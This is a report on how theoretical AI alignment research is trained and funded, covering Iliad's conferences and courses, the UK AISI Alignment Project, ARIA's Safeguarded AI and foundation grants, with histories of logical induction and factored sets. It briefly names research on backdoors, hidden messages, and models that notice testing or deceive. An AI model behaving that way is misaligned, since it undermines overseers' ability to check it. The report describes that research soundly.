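Simplex began with an unexpected message from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to a physicist. Gietelink Oldenziel is now executive director of Iliad, a nonprofit that tries to create such contacts on a larger scale. It grew out of ILIAD, a yearly conference on the mathematics of alignment, and since the start of 2026 it has also trained researchers. (When a reader asked what the capital letters stood for, the replies were all jokes.)

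### Five days in Berkeley

The first conference opened on 28 August 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, two months after MIRI's agent foundations team left. About 120 people came, according to the *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025). Tickets were free, and the organisers offered help with travel and accommodation to people who needed it. They had more applicants than places.

ILIAD calls the event an unconference, meaning that participants propose and lead their own sessions. It also had organised tracks for people who wanted more structure. Paul Riechers of Simplex led the track on computational mechanics, and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus led the one on singular learning theory. Other tracks covered agent foundations and the use of causal models to study what agents have an incentive to do. John Wentworth ran a track on how these subjects fit together. The announced speakers included Vanessa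 Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and James Crutchfield.

The second conference, on 25–29 August 2025, again drew more than 100 people. ILIAD planned for 150 to 200 at the third, on 3–7 August 2026. Both kept the same venue, free tickets and participant-led sessions. ILIAD also runs a smaller meeting on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with about 35 places in March 2026.

A fellowship usually pairs a newcomer with a mentor for a few months. Established theorists instead need colleagues who can follow their work closely enough to improve it, and hardly anyone can. Researchers at MIRI had colleagues working on related problems, but most theorists now work alone or in very small groups, so they have to find such people elsewhere.

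Abram Demski describes how this can happen in *Research Reflections* (2025). In his decade in AI safety, collaborators had tended to start with a shared project and drift apart as each followed their own taste. He felt this reverse at the Carnegie Mellon meeting in spring 2025. He gave roughly the same talk he had been giving all year, and a conversation with Garrabrant afterwards gave him something he could use. Over the summer he turned it into his second paper on trust, for that year's ILIAD. While writing it, he found that he needed Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and a related formalism, finite factored sets, which he had admired without working closely with them.

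Sam Eisenstat wrote up condensation, his theory of concepts, for the same conference. Demski had found Eisenstat's thinking about concepts unclear for years, and the paper cleared up some of it. He considers it a mathematical leap forward for Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which is about whether different minds will settle on the same concepts. Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth about some of the philosophy, however. Demski also noticed that he and Eisenstat had both built a kind of algebra of random variables. He decided Eisenstat's was better and wanted to rework his own ideas in it.

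ILIAD deserves only part of the credit, because these people had known one another for years and the decisive conversation happened at the smaller meeting. Demski also warns that others may not share his sense that the field is converging. But the conference gave two theorists a reason to write down their ideas, and even a close colleague had been struggling to understand Eisenstat's. By April 2026, Iliad was teaching condensation to newcomers.

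### A journal for alignment theory

The ILIAD organisers tried to combine the speed of a web forum with the careful review of a journal for the papers from their first conference. Alignment theorists mostly publish on forums, where a result can appear immediately but nobody is obliged to read it carefully. Academic journals arrange reviews, but the process may take many months, and few editors know who could review a paper on trust between agents.

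The organizers published nine papers about eight months after the event, a delay they called "silly". They had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organizers also found it hard to keep to a consistent standard. They had worried mainly that too few people would submit papers, but enough did, and they thought the overall quality was good.

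For the 2025 conference, they aimed to finish reviewing within two months. They planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an exceptional one. One reviewer of each accepted paper would get another $100 to write a second abstract, covering what the reviewer would have liked to know before reading the paper. Two reviews each for about 25 submissions would cost around $10,000 in basic fees.

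The second abstract could also be useful to funders. An SFF evaluator with nine minutes for an application has time to read a paragraph by someone who has worked through a new formalism, but not to work through it themselves.

A copy of the conference website kept by Longterm Wiki links to the papers submitted for 2025 on OpenReview, a public reviewing site. The links do not show how many papers passed review or whether the organisers met their two-month target. The organisers' longer-term idea was a permanent journal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 in its 2026 round for The Alignment Journal, which Iliad is incubating.

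### From a residency to a monthly course

Iliad's first training programme was a residency with PIBBSS at LISA in London, from 5 January to 13 February 2026. It was mainly for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists at doctoral or postdoctoral level, and paid residents $6,000 to $15,000 for the six weeks, depending on seniority. They worked with a mentor and were meant to finish with a detailed research proposal.

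PIBBSS listed 35 possible topics and marked 20 as more developed, including nearly all the topics about how neural networks learn. It did not mark tiling, Demski's problem, so a resident who chose it would have had to work out more of the project alone.

After this pilot, Iliad split the programme into the Iliad Intensive, a taught course of about a month, and the Iliad Fellowship, which offers three months of mentored research. When it announced them, Iliad said that three months would give fellows enough time to produce substantial research, and that doing well in the Intensive could lead to a place in the Fellowship. Taking the Intensive first makes sense if Alex Altair of Dovetail is right that newcomers need about three months to get up to speed, because they can do some of that learning before the research starts. PIBBSS helped to run the first Fellowship, from June to August 2026.

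Students on the Intensive work from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, usually on a new topic each day. They listen to lectures, read papers, solve mathematical exercises and write some code. For the first course, in April, Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants. Iliad told one person who asked that undergraduate calculus and probability, plus self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would probably have been enough to get into the April course.

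About 15 people took the course in June and about 37 in August, according to Iliad's 2026 advertisement for teaching staff. Applications per course rose tenfold between April and September, which implies about 400 applications for the September course, so Iliad can admit more people and still be more selective. Its director of education, who wrote the advertisement, thought the interest was probably due mostly to the course's novelty and Iliad's outreach.

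The director also acknowledged that nearly all the April modules were created no more than two days before they were taught, and that the order of topics often depended on which teachers were free. One participant called the course "life changing", but others found the teaching uneven or doubted the choice of topics. Iliad now asks its research fellows to do some of the teaching, which helps with the shortage of teachers but takes time out of a fellowship that lasts only three months.

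### What the students learn

Around 20 people wrote the April course, and Iliad published their work as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (2026). It has five parts:

- The alignment problem itself, including how AI companies currently train models to behave and when learning from human feedback would give the right goal.
- Learning theory, including singular learning theory and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.
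- The internal representations of neural networks, including computational mechanics and condensation.
- Agency, including decision theory, world models and the obstacles to safe self-modification.
- Safety guarantees and their limits, including hidden messages and backdoors that nobody can detect.

The module on debate, which gives a good idea of the level, starts from the problem of how a person can check the work of a much more capable AI system. Suppose such a system reports the result of a computation with a million steps, and a second system is rewarded for exposing mistakes. The first has to state what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the second system chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after 20 rounds, only one step is left, which a person can check.

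Doubling the length of the computation adds one round. Students prove that debates of this general kind can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They then study why this might fail in practice. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and real debaters may be unable to find the flaw in a long and convoluted argument. Many real questions also have no steps that a person can easily check.

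Publishing the materials exposed at least one weak point. The section on agency includes the standard argument that an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The contributors concluded that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were trying to maximise a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. A reader who had written a critique of this argument was surprised that the section repeated it without mentioning the objection.

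But an agent can avoid circular preferences without ranking every option. Say it has no preference between a holiday and a car, and still has none when someone adds a dollar to the holiday. No set of scores fits this, because the holiday would have to score the same as the car both with and without the dollar, yet the agent prefers the holiday with the dollar. It can still protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

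In a later exchange under the materials, another reader accepted the point but replied that people often want AI for tasks where every outcome has a rank, such as making a profit. The reader asked for concrete examples of agents with gaps in their preferences that do such tasks well and still let people shut them down. That research question is still open, and a newcomer would learn more from the dispute than from the original claim.

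Other teachers have started to use the materials. Fields Academy, the teaching arm of the Fields Institute, lists them as suggested reading for a graduate course on mathematics for AI safety. Dovetail recommended them to its newest fellows, who liked them.

### The 2026 programmes

Besides the residency and the summer Fellowship, Iliad advertised ten programmes starting in 2026. The dates and allowances for the later Intensives and the autumn Fellowship come from Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026).

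| Programme | Dates | Place | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | April | London | 4 weeks | $5,000 |
| Intensive | 6 June – 3 July | London | 4 weeks | $5,000 |
| Intensive | 10–28 August | Berkeley | 3 weeks | $5,000 |
| Intensive | 7 September – 2 October | London | 4 weeks | $5,000 |
| Autumn Fellowship | 7 September – 4 December | London | 3 months | $6,000 a month |
| Intensive | 5–30 October | Berkeley | 4 weeks | $5,000 |
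| Extra Fellowship | From October | London or San Francisco Bay Area | 11 weeks | "Fully funded" |
| Intensive | 2–27 November | London | 4 weeks | $5,000 |
| Extra Fellowship | 2 November – 5 February 2027 | London or San Francisco Bay Area | 14 weeks | "Fully funded" |
| Extra Fellowship | 1 December – 5 March 2027 | London or San Francisco Bay Area | 14 weeks | "Fully funded" |

The $5,000 is for travel and housing, so someone who leaves a job to take the course earns nothing for the month. The autumn Fellowship's allowance is also for travel and housing, but it totals about $18,000, which is closer to a salary.

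Iliad added the three extra Fellowships partly because it had enough good applicants and partly because "Timelines are short," as it wrote in its announcement of the extra cohorts (2026). Gietelink Oldenziel had written that superintelligence might plausibly arrive by Christmas 2026 if companies kept racing, but the last of these fellows will not finish until March 2027.

### Who pays for it

The clearest funding figure is for the 2025 conference. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $326,630 to Epistea, a Czech charity, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*. If the grants covered the whole event, it cost roughly $3,000 per person, a tenth of what PIBBSS estimates for a fellow. A list of grants that Open Philanthropy published that July showed only $200,000. Open Philanthropy updated the figure in September, after the conference, so the organisers may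 have had to plan without knowing the final amount.

SFF recommended up to $179,000 for Iliad in 2026, but $159,000 of that is a matching pledge that depends on what other donors give. The full sum would not have covered the allowances for the August course, which come to $185,000 ($5,000 for each of 37 people). Iliad also has about 15 to 20 full-time staff, so it must get much of its money elsewhere, but it has not published a total budget or a full list of funders. PIBBSS receives the SFF money on behalf of both Iliad and the journal.

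Iliad wants to run an Intensive every month in both London and the Bay Area in 2027, if it can find the money and the applicants. With 37 students in each, the courses would take almost 900 students a year and require about $4.4 million for allowances alone. In June 2026, Iliad was advertising for a grant writer.

### Do fellows leave with money for further research?

Iliad promised to help the January residents apply to Open Philanthropy, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, hoping to secure another 6 to 24 months of funding for their projects. The autumn Fellowship has the same aim, according to an AI-written summary on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board*. Iliad has published no figures on how many residents or fellows obtained such funding.

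It is too early to expect grants for the autumn fellows, whose programme was due to end on 4 December. The residents finished in February, in time for SFF's April deadline, but SFF did not plan to announce its decisions until September. Successful applicants would have waited seven months after the residency unless they got a speculation grant or money from another funder. The summer fellows missed the SFF deadline because their programme began in June. They could apply to Lightcone Commons by 23 August, about a week before their programme ended, and expect an answer in October.

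Iliad decided what it wanted the summer fellows to produce only after they had started, which left them less time to write a convincing proposal. It offers extensions to the Fellowship that could cover the wait for a funder's decision, but it has not said how many people get one or for how long. In June it advertised for a Fellowship director, whose duties would include keeping track of former fellows.

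## Do governments and large foundations now pay for theory, and for how long?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a coalition of governments, companies and charities that has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research projects. Iliad included AISI on its list of funders for its January 2026 residents, but the coalition had already stopped taking applications in September 2025. When AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it said that another round would open that summer. By August, however, a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

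The awards are large for this field. They average about £450,000, or roughly $600,000, while the average LTFF grant was $42,000. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million. An analysis reported in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million for the previous year. (Transformer is a news site, and Open Philanthropy is its main funder.)

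Some of the money comes from AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £12 million in extra funding that AISI announced in February 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also belong to the coalition, along with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes.

### Applying to the Alignment Project

According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a project's lead researcher must have an employment contract with a university, nonprofit or company for as long as the grant lasts, which excludes most doctoral students. Independent researchers can still apply, and AISI usually pairs them with an organisation that receives and manages the grant. This avoids some of the legal work that slowed the LTFF's grants to individuals. The arrangement helps newcomers less, because AISI is less likely to approve applicants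 who cannot show successful past work in the field.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had applicants start with a short form. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. AISI planned to assess the forms in one week. It received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101. Five hundred words are enough to describe an experiment on a language model, but a theorist with an unfamiliar formalism would use most of them on definitions.

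Shortlisted applicants had about four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, an AISI expert who advised them on the question, the method and the budget. MIRI complained in 2016 that busy reviewers could not appreciate its work without long discussions, and this stage provides some of that discussion. Sponsors come to understand the proposals during those weeks, but they do not sit on the panel that assesses the final versions, because AISI wants to avoid "advocacy bias".

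Sixty projects received funding, about 7% of those that applied but well over half of the shortlist. Proposals had to pass all five tests: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability to deliver. One weakness was therefore enough for rejection, whereas SFF can fund a project that only one evaluator loves.

Actionability is probably the hardest test for theorists. AISI wants clear, tangible outputs, an account of how people will learn about or use them, and some thought for what industry or regulators need. It accepts research papers as outputs and says it has no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and long-term benefits. A theorem would therefore count, but the applicant has to say in advance roughly what it will be and when it will be ready. Abram Demski, for example, could have promised a paper on trust between agents within a year,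 but not that it would settle the problem.

### Payment and length

How long an award lasts depends partly on which member of the coalition pays. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funds directly, and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The upper limit matches the two-year posts at the Fields Institute. At least one award lasts the full two years. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a grant that pays five people for that period to work full-time on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

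Grantees normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, though in exceptional cases AISI will consider one payment in advance. A university can pay its staff while it waits, but a small group needs savings to do so. CORAL, the two-person group led by Vanessa Kosoy, was spending about $33,000 a month, so even a short delay would be a problem if it had no other donors. Still, an average Alignment Project award would cover about a year and a half of CORAL's spending, far more than its 2025 SFF award.

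Grantees also typically have monthly calls with their sponsor and must write a final report. If they cannot finish the project, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back, unless they have a valid reason. If a grantee moves to another university, the agreement ends, because it is with the university and not the researcher.

The grants can pay for salaries and some overheads but not training, because AISI expects teams to have the necessary skills already. A grant could therefore support someone after a fellowship, but would not pay for the fellowship itself.

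### The theory that fits AISI's priorities

*Our priority research areas*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), arranges its topics roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a funding notice for researchers, lists information theory and cryptography first, followed by computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, and guarantees in reinforcement learning. Cognitive science, interpretability, benchmarks and methods for training models come later. AISI does not mark where theory ends, but every topic up to and including reinforcement learning can produce theorems.

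Under learning theory, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether researchers can draw a "phase diagram" of training. A phase diagram of water shows the temperatures and pressures at which it is ice, liquid or steam. One for training would show which conditions lead a network to memorise its data rather than generalise, or to deceive rather than use tools harmlessly. AISI suggests singular learning theory as a source of quantities to measure, including a local version of the learning coefficient, λ.

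Kosoy's programme also builds on learning theory, and the debate method that Iliad teaches belongs to complexity theory. AISI's list has no heading for agent foundations, but a proposal on that subject could still qualify, because AISI accepts work outside the list if it addresses one of two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Whether an agent will keep its goals when it builds a successor is clearly relevant to the design of safe systems, but the applicant would have to make that case within the 500 words.

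The AI Security Institute (AISI) chose its topics partly to bring in new people. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, it says it deliberately picked areas that the AI safety community underrates. That should suit a complexity theorist new to alignment, perhaps more than someone who has spent ten years on a problem the community already knows.

Some of the project's advisers favour proofs. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argues in a statement published by the AI Security Institute that provable guarantees are the right approach when a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. A safeguard may pass every ordinary test and still fail against a capable system searching for a way round it. Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar point about deliberate attacks.

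### What the coalition has funded

Nine of the projects illustrate the range, including the three examples in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues will apply mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules, such as those for auctions, that lead self-interested people to produce a desired result. They will also study "memory design". A developer can make an AI system forget a test and then test it again, whereas a person would remember the test, so some rules that would not work on people may work on AI systems.

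Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying how neural networks train. The usual methods behave somewhat like a ball rolling downhill with friction until it stops in a valley, and it is hard to predict which one. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, in effect removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving and its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They want to know whether the method works on larger networks and whether it can steer training towards a complex but aligned solution when a simpler, misaligned one is available.

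LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that tracks how trustworthy its sources are. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment.

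Four more projects are in Canada. As Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports, each receives $165,000 for a year, presumably in Canadian dollars, and may get a second year. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, pays for them as a member of the coalition. One year of all four costs $660,000, so the $1 million in the title must allow for some extensions or other costs. The researchers also receive computing resources and expert support. The projects are:

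- Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto will use game theory to look for provable guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together.
- Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta will study whether corrective training can reliably remove bad behaviour that appears after a model is in use, and how little data it needs.
- Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto will train networks on simulated data from high-energy physics. Because the researchers know exactly what produced the data, they can check whether a network has learned it, much as Simplex does with Mess3.
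- Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta will estimate the probability of very rare failures.

Jiang's problem shows why testing alone may be inadequate. If a model fails dangerously once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 99% chance of finding nothing. A model that fails a hundred times less often would look almost the same in that test. Statisticians have tools for estimating how likely rare events are without waiting for them to happen, and Jiang wants to apply these tools to language models.

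The other two are the Tübingen project and one led by Ben Van Roy in Stanford's department of management science and engineering, according to the department's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Van Roy's work is mathematical, as are the projects on mechanism design, game theory, corrective training and rare failures, so five of the nine are mainly theory, on a generous definition. Silverstein and Ganguli's project and Kahn's combine theory with experiments. Seven of the nine are at universities. The exceptions, LawZero and the ELLIS Institute, are both much larger than CORAL or Dovetail.

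Funders and universities chose to publicise these nine projects, so the proportions may differ among projects they did not publicise. Still, the nine suggest that much of the new money for theory goes to professors who already have a salary. None of the nine projects addresses the questions that MIRI's agent foundations team left behind.

### ARIA's search for guarantees

ARIA has reached smaller groups, including Dovetail and CORAL. Its main effort in this area is Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, sets out the plan. Dalrymple, the programme director, objects that current safety tests cover only a finite set of questions. If testers find a problem, they know that the system is unsafe, but if they find none they have learned little about the questions they didn't ask. Dalrymple wants a statement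 of this form:

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p, for every starting condition C in a family I.

The family can be infinite, so no amount of testing could establish this. It needs a proof.

One suggested application is balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. AI models would first help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise safety requirement, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. Developers would then train a controller in a way that makes it easier to verify. Another AI model would search for a proof that the controller meets the requirement and turn that proof into a certificate. A proof checker that people have formally verified would then confirm that every step is correct.

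The checker would reject a faulty proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. But the guarantee is only about the model of the grid, so people have to trust that model, and teams of human experts would have to audit it. If they overlooked a way for the grid to fail, the power could still go out even though the proof was valid.

The first part of the programme needs much new theory. Dalrymple wants one mathematical language in which experts can describe power grids, epidemics and much else, and then combine the descriptions, since a lockdown, for instance, changes the demand for electricity. The language must also handle both uncertainty with known probabilities and "Knightian" uncertainty, where there is no good basis for assigning any. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism also deals with both, which makes ARIA a more natural funder for CORAL than most.

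ARIA planned to fund several academic groups for the theory and to publish their work openly. It planned to give the machine learning work to one large organisation in Britain, which would have strict security and leave much of its research unpublished. Small groups could therefore hope to join only the theoretical part. After public feedback, Dalrymple moved early work on applications from last to second, right after the first call for theory, so that researchers would know sooner what users need. The programme also moved closer to practice by accepting some methods whose answers are guaranteed correct only in the limit, provided that the researchers also train the system against deliberate attempts to make it fail.

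Dalrymple justifies the emphasis on applications with a simple game-theory model. If the leading developers agreed to use superhuman AI only within systems that have such guarantees, they would have to wait while researchers built those systems, and would earn only part of AI's economic value in the meantime. Dalrymple estimates that people currently expect a wait of about 30 years and 3% of the value, so no developer would want the agreement. With a shorter wait and more of the value, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from an agreement but each would gain more by breaking it.

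A successful programme might change the expectations to about 13 years and 6%. In Dalrymple's model, that produces a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do. These numbers are rough guesses, and small changes to them could alter the outcome. But the model explains why a programme so dependent on mathematics aims to end with a demonstration in an industry where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

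Dovetail's work has little to do with electricity grids, and ARIA funds it under Mathematics for Safe AI, the broader theme from which the programme grew. Dalrymple says ARIA is interested in fundamental research that could open up new approaches to safety in three to ten years. Yet Dovetail's summer 2026 fellowship, which ARIA paid for, guaranteed only ten weeks.

### Foundations and their preference for organisations

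Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has made at least one large grant for theory since it reduced its support for MIRI's research. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records a grant of $1,557,000 in January 2025 to Timaeus, the singular learning theory group. The money was for operating expenses, so the researchers can change direction without renegotiating milestones, which may matter as much for theory as the size of the grant. PIBBSS received a similar sum for its fellowship a few months later.

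Both recipients are organisations, and individuals may find it harder to get support. Coefficient Giving, for example, set a higher bar for individuals and companies than for nonprofits in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, though that call was not for alignment theory. It expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $1 million for six months to two years, and told applicants to expect a first response in six to eight weeks.

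The call closed on 6 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer than planned. Applicants who had asked for two years of money could not expect the fund to renew it.

Smaller foundations sometimes commit for longer. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 for 2021–2025 to Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University, who used it to set up a laboratory on the foundations of decision and game theory. That is only $100,000 to $125,000 a year, about what Demski asked for as a single salary. But Conitzer could plan several years ahead, and the university would still employ him when the grant ended.

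| Funder | Amount | Length | Recipients | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000–1 million per project | 4–6 months if AISI pays directly; 6–24 months in general | Universities, nonprofits and companies; individuals usually through a host | Monthly payment in arrears, with milestones; closed to new applications |
| CIFAR, within the Alignment Project | $165,000 a year | 1 year, possibly 2 | Four researchers at Canadian universities | An extension is not certain |
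| ARIA, Mathematics for Safe AI | Up to £500,000 | Dovetail's 2026 fellowship had to end by mid-August | Includes small groups such as Dovetail | Dovetail's 2026 fellows had to work in Britain |
| Coefficient Giving | $1.56 million to Timaeus; $1.69 million to PIBBSS | No stated period | Organisations in both cases | Operating expenses for Timaeus; a fellowship for PIBBSS |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $500,000 | 2021–2025 | A professor at Carnegie Mellon | To establish a laboratory |

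## Can research that takes years be done on grants of months?

Two well-documented projects show roughly how long theoretical work can take. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI took a little over three years to go from a first idea to their paper on logical induction. Garrabrant's later theory of factored sets took at least three and a half years, and several people worked on it. Both projects took far longer than any fellowship at PIBBSS or Dovetail, though two successes can't establish how long a typical project takes, and failed projects are seldom so well documented.

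### Logical induction, 2013 to 2016

Logical induction is a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. An AI system that reasons about another system's code, or its own, can rarely work out every consequence in time.

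Garrabrant wanted a method for assigning probabilities that met two requirements. The first concerned facts too hard to compute, such as the first digit of a number too large for any computer to write out. About 30% of a long list of such numbers should begin with 1, so a reasoner that cannot find any further pattern in the time available should give each number a 30% chance of doing so. The second was that probabilities should respect logic in the long run, so that a statement never ends up less probable than one that implies it. By mid-2015 he had a separate algorithm for each requirement but none that met both.

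The solution was to treat each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, with the share's price as the statement's probability. Suppose the price of "this number begins with 1" stays at 10 cents. A trader who buys one share for every number on the list collects $1 about 30% of the time, gaining 20 cents a share on average. Or suppose A implies B, but a share in A costs 60 cents and a share in B costs 50. A trader can sell A, buy B and keep the 10-cent difference, because B pays out whenever A does.

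In both examples, bad probabilities let a trader turn a small stake into unlimited profit. Garrabrant realised that if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could do this, the prices would have to meet both requirements. The method turned out to have other good properties too, such as learning to treat its future probabilities as more reliable than its current ones.

He had this idea in February 2016 while walking to work, and he and his colleague Jessica Taylor proved the central results that day. Cleaning up the theory took about six more months, and the paper came out in September.

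Garrabrant had started thinking about the problem in June 2013 and was not on MIRI's payroll for the first 21 months. In December 2013 he described a proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew only from a local discussion group. Demski was almost the only other person working on the same problem, and had a better version of the proposal. They set up a local research group linked to MIRI. Garrabrant's proposal failed because, under it, learning that A implies B could make B much less probable. The group then spent about six months looking for a way to handle the uncomputable digits and found nothing that worked.

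Garrabrant found a first, ugly algorithm in March 2015. MIRI hired him as a contractor, then as a full-time employee in December, two months before the breakthrough. A funder who had paid him for three months in late 2014 would have received a list of failed attempts. After March 2015 he had new results every few months, so a series of one-year grants might have been enough if the funders had found someone who could recognize the intermediate results as progress.

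### Factored sets, 2021 to 2024

Scientists often describe causes with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph also shows which variables are independent of each other. It no longer reliably shows these independences when one variable is an exact function of others, as happens whenever people describe the same system both in detail and in summary.

Suppose a heating system responds to the average of ten thermometers, with some random error. Someone who knows the average learns nothing more about the heating from the ten separate readings, and someone who knows all ten readings learns nothing more from the average. Under the rules for graphs, these two facts together imply that the heating is independent of the thermometers. That is false, so no graph of these variables can represent all the independences correctly.

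*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) replaces the graph with a set of independent sources of randomness, like a row of dice. Every variable is a function of the dice. Its history is the set of dice that affect it, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no dice. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent however the dice are loaded. A more general version covers the case where the value of a third variable is known.

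The condition about loading the dice excludes coincidences. If you toss two fair coins, seeing the first doesn't help you predict whether they match, but only because the second is exactly fair. If the second lands heads 51% of the time, a match has a 51% chance when the first coin is heads and a 49% chance when it is tails. The first coin's result and whether the coins match both depend on the first coin, so they are not structurally independent. Histories also give an order in time, in which A comes before B if every die that affects A also affects B.

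Garrabrant and colleagues hope that a theory covering several levels of detail will help researchers interpret neural networks and understand systems that are best described by their goals. They do not work out in the paper how the theory applies to neural networks.

According to the dated posts listed under *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant introduced the theory in May 2021, 43 months before the 2024 paper. The research took longer than that, because Sam Eisenstat, also at MIRI, had already worked out some of the earlier ideas and examples. In *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, Matthias Mayer presents a bachelor's thesis that rebuilt the theory in a form Mayer finds more natural. The thesis also proved that a computer can always work out what a set of observed independences implies, a problem Garrabrant had left open. Mayer later found a more elegant proof of the main theorem.

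Magdalena Wache published an illustrated explanation of the theory in December 2022 and was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. Wache wrote most of the final paper, connected it to the literature on causality and turned informal arguments into proofs. Two academics, Leon Lang in Amsterdam and Holger Dell in Frankfurt and Copenhagen, helped with the paper's presentation.

| Period | Work | Who supported it |
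|---|---|---|
| June 2013 – March 2015 | Logical induction: a failed proposal, then failed algorithms | Garrabrant was not yet on MIRI's payroll |
| March – December 2015 | Logical induction: separate algorithms for the two requirements | MIRI, under contract |
| December 2015 – September 2016 | Logical induction: the trading idea and the paper | MIRI, as employer |
| 2021 | Factored sets: the theory and its first proof | MIRI, as employer |
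| After 2021 | Factored sets: Mayer's new version and better proof | Mayer's affiliations are MIRI and "independent" |
| 2022–2024 | Factored sets: Wache's explanation and the final paper | Wache's affiliations are MIRI and PIBBSS; Lang and Dell had university posts |

The entries for Mayer and Wache are affiliations, which suggest who paid them but don't prove it. Even so, the history of factored sets is fairly encouraging for short fellowships, because a fellow helped finish a theory that an employee had begun. But Wache had known the subject well for at least a year before the fellowship, and could build on a theorem that Garrabrant had already proved. The first 21 months of logical induction would have been much harder to divide into three-month projects for different people.

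### How much time is left after onboarding

Alex Altair of Dovetail estimates that a newcomer to agent foundations needs about three months to get up to speed. If that is right, a grant of T months leaves T − 3 months for research. Dovetail's advertisements suggest six weeks, so the table shows both.

| Length of support | Example | Share left after three months | Share left after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
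| 3 months | PIBBSS fellowship | 0% | 50% |
| 7 months | Dovetail's first fellowship, with its longest extension | 57% | 79% |
| 12 months | Longest PIBBSS affiliate term | 75% | 87.5% |
| 24 months | Fields Institute postdoctoral post | 87.5% | 94% |

Lengthening a grant from three months to seven adds 57 percentage points to the share of time left after onboarding, while lengthening it from 12 months to 24 adds only 12.5. A funder who cares only about onboarding should therefore worry most about the shortest grants.

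A person has to get up to speed only once, so the same money pays for more research time when fewer people share it. Suppose a funder can pay for 48 months of work and each person needs three months to get up to speed. One theorist who stays for all four years does 45 months of research. Four newcomers with a year each do 36 between them, and 16 newcomers with three months each do none. The last figure is too low, because people learn at different speeds and often start learning before the money arrives. Santiago Cifuentes wrote a full paper within about three months of joining Dovetail, and Wache's fellowship also led to a paper.

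### The chance of four unbroken years

A theorist funded by one-year grants needs three renewals to work for four years. If each renewal has a 70% chance of success, the theorist has a 34% chance of getting all three, and on average would work for about two and a half of the four years before the first refusal. The 70% is an illustration, so the table also includes a more generous figure.

| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | Four unbroken years at 70% | Four unbroken years at 90% |
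|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 0.5% | 21% |
| 6 months | 7 | 8% | 48% |
| 1 year | 3 | 34% | 73% |
| 2 years | 1 | 70% | 90% |

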